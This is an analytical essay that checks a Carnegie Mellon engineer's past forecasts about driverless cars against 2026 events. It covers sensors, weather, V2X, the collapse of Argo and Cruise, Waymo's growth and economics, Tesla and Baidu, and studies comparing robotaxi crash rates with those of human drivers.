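Waymo agrees with Rajkumar about sensors. In September 2026 it argued that driverless cars need several kinds to be safe at scale, in contrast to Tesla's reliance on cameras, according to BriefTea's *Waymo expands robotaxi service before Tesla's Cybercab launch*. Waymo competes with Tesla, so it is not a neutral source. Its success with lidar also doesn't prove that cameras alone cannot work, especially since Rajkumar gave no date by which they might catch up. He conceded that lidar was still somewhat expensive in 2023. The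 cost matters less for a taxi that runs all day than for a private car that is parked most of the time, and Reers expected Level 4 vehicles to be shared for that reason.

Weather was a large part of Rajkumar's case in 2015. He told the AP that heavy rain, snow and fog would "plague us" for quite some time, as would poor light and covered lane markings. By 2023 he was less pessimistic about the sensors. Companies were trying heaters, wipers and enclosures to keep them clean, radar worked in bad weather, and lidar worked "pretty well" in moderate rain and snow. He thought the harder question was whether the sensors could detect objects on the road in every combination of weather and light. He said this was why early robotaxi services had started in places with little rain or snow.

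The pattern has not entirely gone away. In October 2026 Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). None of these places is known for hard winters, although Orlando often gets heavy rain. Pittsburgh, where Waymo has been testing, will be a better test of how its cars handle snow.

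Rajkumar's case for V2X has fared worse as a forecast, though the idea is sound. A traffic signal that broadcasts its state by radio can inform a car several hundred meters away, a distance he put at five to ten times the range of computer vision. The car needs no AI to read the message, and it can also learn of crashes and road closures ahead. His 2015 forecast tied early city driving to such traffic lights. In 2023, Reers pointed out that carmakers and regions used different systems and that somebody had to pay for the roadside equipment. Waymo now runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, by Potter's count, without a general V2X network, so such a network was not a precondition for Level 4.

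V2X might still have prevented some of the failures. A message that a ramp was closed would have been valuable on Route 101, and Pennsylvania's work-zone project set out to test that kind of radio link. Such a message would work only if the road crew sent it and kept it current. An agency could also send closures over the ordinary mobile network without equipping every traffic signal. V2X would probably have helped little in the San Francisco blackout, because a signal without backup power cannot broadcast.

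### What newer AI changes

Of the points Rajkumar made in 2023, the one about unfamiliar objects has held up worst. Models trained on huge general collections of images and text can now identify many things that no driving dataset contains, so Bayen's sheep are much less of a problem than they were. Developers also create rare scenes in simulation and train on those, so a car's software can learn from a hazard before the car meets it on the road. Simulation helps less with hazards that nobody has imagined, which were half of Rajkumar's complaint.

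A car also has to work out how the objects it recognizes relate to each other. Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person may be a pedestrian waiting to cross, and the car should stop, let them cross and drive on. If the person is holding the pole up, they are probably a construction worker, and the car has to wait until the sign turns to "slow". Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the car still has to tell these two situations apart in moving traffic. The school buses, closed lanes and police hand signals look more like this problem than like Rajkumar's kangaroo.

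General models have also become much better at interpreting such scenes, and a car that can reason about a worker with a sign has less need for a thousand examples. But the most experienced robotaxi company couldn't handle the freeway closures of November 2026, even after spending the summer on that problem. Koopman thinks it is "easily a decade" before cars handle enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, if they ever do. He doesn't explain that estimate, which could well be too long given how fast AI has improved since 2023.

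## What the robotaxi companies delivered

Rajkumar doubted the business as well as the engineering. In October 2022, just after Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their self-driving venture in Pittsburgh, he wrote in an email to The Verge (2022) that robotaxi companies had been spending "tons of money with zero revenues" and that this could not last long. He called Argo "the first domino to fall" and expected others in the sector to follow. Cruise followed in 2024, but Waymo is still operating and now provides more than half a million rides a week.

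### Argo AI and Cruise

By the time Rajkumar wrote, many people in the industry agreed with him. Argo had been considering a stock market listing only 18 months earlier, but Fortune (2022) reported that hopes of an imminent rollout had since faded. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were "a long way off". Rajkumar gave no date and didn't say which companies would fail or how many.

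Rajkumar got two details wrong. Argo was not the first company to quit, since Lyft had given up its project in 2021 and Uber had quit after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Revenues were also not quite zero, because Waymo was charging for driverless rides in Phoenix and Cruise had begun to do so that year. But the fares were tiny compared with the spending, so his argument still holds.

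Cruise's end began on October 2, 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and then dragged her as it tried to pull over, so the fallback itself did some of the harm. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) names this crash and Uber's as the two that were enough to shut down whole programs. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

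Rajkumar was therefore right that another company would fail, but lack of revenue was only part of the reason. Cruise had already lost billions of dollars when the crisis broke, according to Fortune (2023), and a carmaker's shareholders had to tolerate those losses. Waymo kept operating after one of its cars struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries and prompting a federal investigation, so a bad crash does not always finish a robotaxi company. The domino image is also misleading, because there is little sign that Argo's closure brought Cruise down. Both companies had the same weakness, an owner that could make money more easily by selling ordinary cars.

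Fortune (2024) reported that General Motors turned instead to self-driving features for privately owned cars. That choice fits well with Rajkumar's 2021 forecast to the House that private cars would gain most in the near term. GM's exit left Tesla as the only American carmaker in the robotaxi race, alongside Alphabet (Google's parent company, which owns Waymo), Amazon and several Chinese firms. Alphabet and Amazon can afford to lose money for a long time. The situation that Rajkumar thought "simply cannot last long" had lasted more than a decade at Google, which in 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

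Almost all of Rajkumar's known remarks on particular companies are in the Argo email and his earlier comments on Google, Uber and Tesla. He has no known comments on Cruise's crash and closure, Waymo's expansion or Tesla's robotaxis. Reporters covering those events have often quoted Koopman, another Carnegie Mellon engineer who is easily confused with Rajkumar.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with a limited start in Austin in 2024. In Phoenix, its cars drove only 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 but 20.9 million in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues.

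Waymo's paid rides grew tenfold in under two years, from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. In between, the company passed 400,000 a week across six metropolitan areas, according to its own *Accelerating our global growth* (2026).

New cities also began to open faster. In July 2026 Waymo said it would soon start driving without a human specialist in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, with only employees as passengers. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that by early September the company was gradually admitting the public in three of the four. Waymo had taken about four years to open its first four cities. It could hardly have opened three more within two months of the July announcement if engineers had to work through a new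 long tail of rare situations from the beginning in every city.

Sources differ on the number of cities. Compton put it at 14 in September. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave 13 operating areas in November, and Potter counted 15 metropolitan areas. "Open" can also mean different things. In Houston, Waymo admitted people from a waiting list in February and everyone in August.

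Waymo aimed for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in mid-November its spokesperson was still saying "over half a million", and Alphabet had given no weekly figure at its two previous earnings calls. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects Alphabet to report about 650,000 at the next call and puts the chance of more than 880,000 at one in ten. Waymo will probably miss its target, partly because of the freeway order and recalls in November.

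California publishes better figures because its utilities regulator requires them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. But third-quarter rides fell 3% from the second quarter, and Hubbard links the weak July and August to the suspension of freeway rides that began in May. More than half of Waymo's rides are probably still in California, so losing freeways there again matters a good deal.

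### Whether it can pay for itself

Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion. The company named several well-known venture investors, but Bloomberg reported that $13 billion came from Alphabet, according to Claims Journal. Outsiders therefore put in about $3 billion, which is still a large bet but weaker evidence of outside confidence than the $16 billion total suggests.

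Alphabet reports Waymo's results within a segment called Other Bets and does not publish the company's losses separately. As a rough estimate, 500,000 rides a week at an average fare of $20, which is a guess, would bring in about $520 million a year. Spread over the 4,488 cars in the November recalls, that is about 16 rides a day and $116,000 a year for each car. Waymo has to pay for the car, electricity, cleaning, insurance, remote staff and software development out of this revenue. The February funding round raised about 30 times the estimated annual revenue.

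Rajkumar's claim of "zero revenues" is out of date, but nobody outside Waymo can tell whether it makes a profit on a ride, let alone whether it will recover what Alphabet has spent.

Rajkumar's 2021 objection to the cost of a paid attendant no longer applies to Waymo, which has removed the attendant. Its remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times per 100 rides. If each stop took two minutes, which is a guess, only two or three would be in progress statewide at a typical moment. Waymo needs more than two or three remote staff to cover busy periods and emergencies, but far fewer than one per car.

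Waymo also bears the cost of driving without riders. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, 47.9% of them with no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The average ride was 4.25 miles, but the fleet drove about eight miles per ride. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the freeway suspension had left them badly spread out. The first explanation would be the most worrying for the business, while the second might be a sign of growth.

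### Tesla and Baidu

Tesla is far behind Waymo in miles driven without a human supervisor in the car. By late July 2026, about a year after its Austin service opened, Tesla's cars had driven about 380,000 unsupervised miles in total, according to the car news site Electrek. Waymo was driving more than that in a day. It is unclear what share of Tesla's rides now run without a supervisor in the car.

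The mileage is also too small to judge the cars' safety. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have one or two in 380,000 miles. Tesla's cars could have had no crashes over that distance and still be no safer than the average driver. If Tesla's camera-only approach works, it may be able to expand quickly because it already builds cars in large numbers. Rajkumar's remark that cameras would fall short for a long time would then look much worse than it does now.

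Baidu, whose plans Rajkumar cited to the House, runs a robotaxi service in China called Apollo Go. The service is at least large enough for a single fault to disrupt a city. According to a Semafor newsletter that a reader quoted in the comments on Gunther's blog, about 100 of the cars suddenly stopped in the streets of Wuhan in 2026, stranding some passengers in fast traffic, and China suspended new robotaxi licenses. This is thin evidence of the fleet's size, and it does not settle whether Chinese companies are ahead, as Rajkumar believed.

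### Crashes compared with human drivers

The best recent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four urban areas and years. They left out freeways because driverless Waymo cars did not use them then. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, with 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for humans, according to Smart Cities Dive.

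Robotaxi and human crash counts are hard to compare fairly because federal rules made robotaxi companies report even trivial contact, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers reduced 1,692 federal records from all the companies to 977 separate incidents, and then to 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read each crash description to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. About 22% of the crashes met that standard, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo.

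This method depends on judgment, and the companies wrote the descriptions. But only a large error by the researchers would reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 serious crashes in 50 million miles, so the researchers would have had to dismiss about 139 by mistake, roughly half of all the driverless Waymo crashes they set aside.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The San Francisco figure may understate Waymo's advantage, because the researchers compared its cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs.

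Waymo's analysis adjusts for this by giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It covers 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 in five metropolitan areas. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, regardless of fault, than average human drivers would have had on the same streets. IIHS, which has no stake in the result, found 81% fewer in its smaller sample. Such close agreement makes the result fairly convincing, although both analyses relied on Waymo for its mileage.

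The table shows Waymo's count of injury crashes by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
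| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably hit a Waymo from behind, since IIHS found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers do. IIHS also found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human drivers. If the cautious driving that Rajkumar recommended does cause more crashes from behind, the effect was too small to raise Waymo's rate above that of human drivers.

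A fair objection to comparing robotaxis with the average human driver is that the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested the point about old cars by comparing liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). New equipment therefore explains little of the gap. There is still no comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody has a good local estimate of how often they crash.

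These results apply only to the roads and conditions where the robotaxis operated. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and covers only cities without appreciable snow. The crash counts also omit most of the problems of 2025 and 2026, because a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance or enters a closed lane without hitting anything does not count as a crash.

Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. About 42,000 people die on American roads over 3.2 trillion miles a year, or 1.3 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the 271.3 million miles Waymo analyzed would include three or four deaths, and probably fewer on city streets, where traffic is slower. A single crash could change the comparison considerably. IIHS found no fatal crashes in its data, but average human drivers would have about an even chance of going 50 million miles without one.

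Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately, but it reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. That is encouraging because serious injuries and deaths both tend to come from violent impacts. If its cars halved the death rate, Waymo would need roughly two billion miles for a good chance of proving it. At six million miles a week, it would reach that total in about five years.

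### Share of American driving

FutureSearch put Waymo's driverless mileage at about six million miles a week in late November 2026. That is 312 million miles a year, or just under 0.01% of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive, about one mile in 10,000. If nearly half of Waymo's miles are driven without a passenger, as in California, Waymo carries passengers for about one mile in 20,000.

A resident of central San Francisco may see a robotaxi every few minutes, while most Americans have never been near one. *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske and Schmitz, 2026) concluded that robotaxis had arrived "but only in some cities".

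The share could still grow quickly. Waymo's mileage in California nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If its national mileage doubled every year, it would reach a tenth of all American driving in about ten years.
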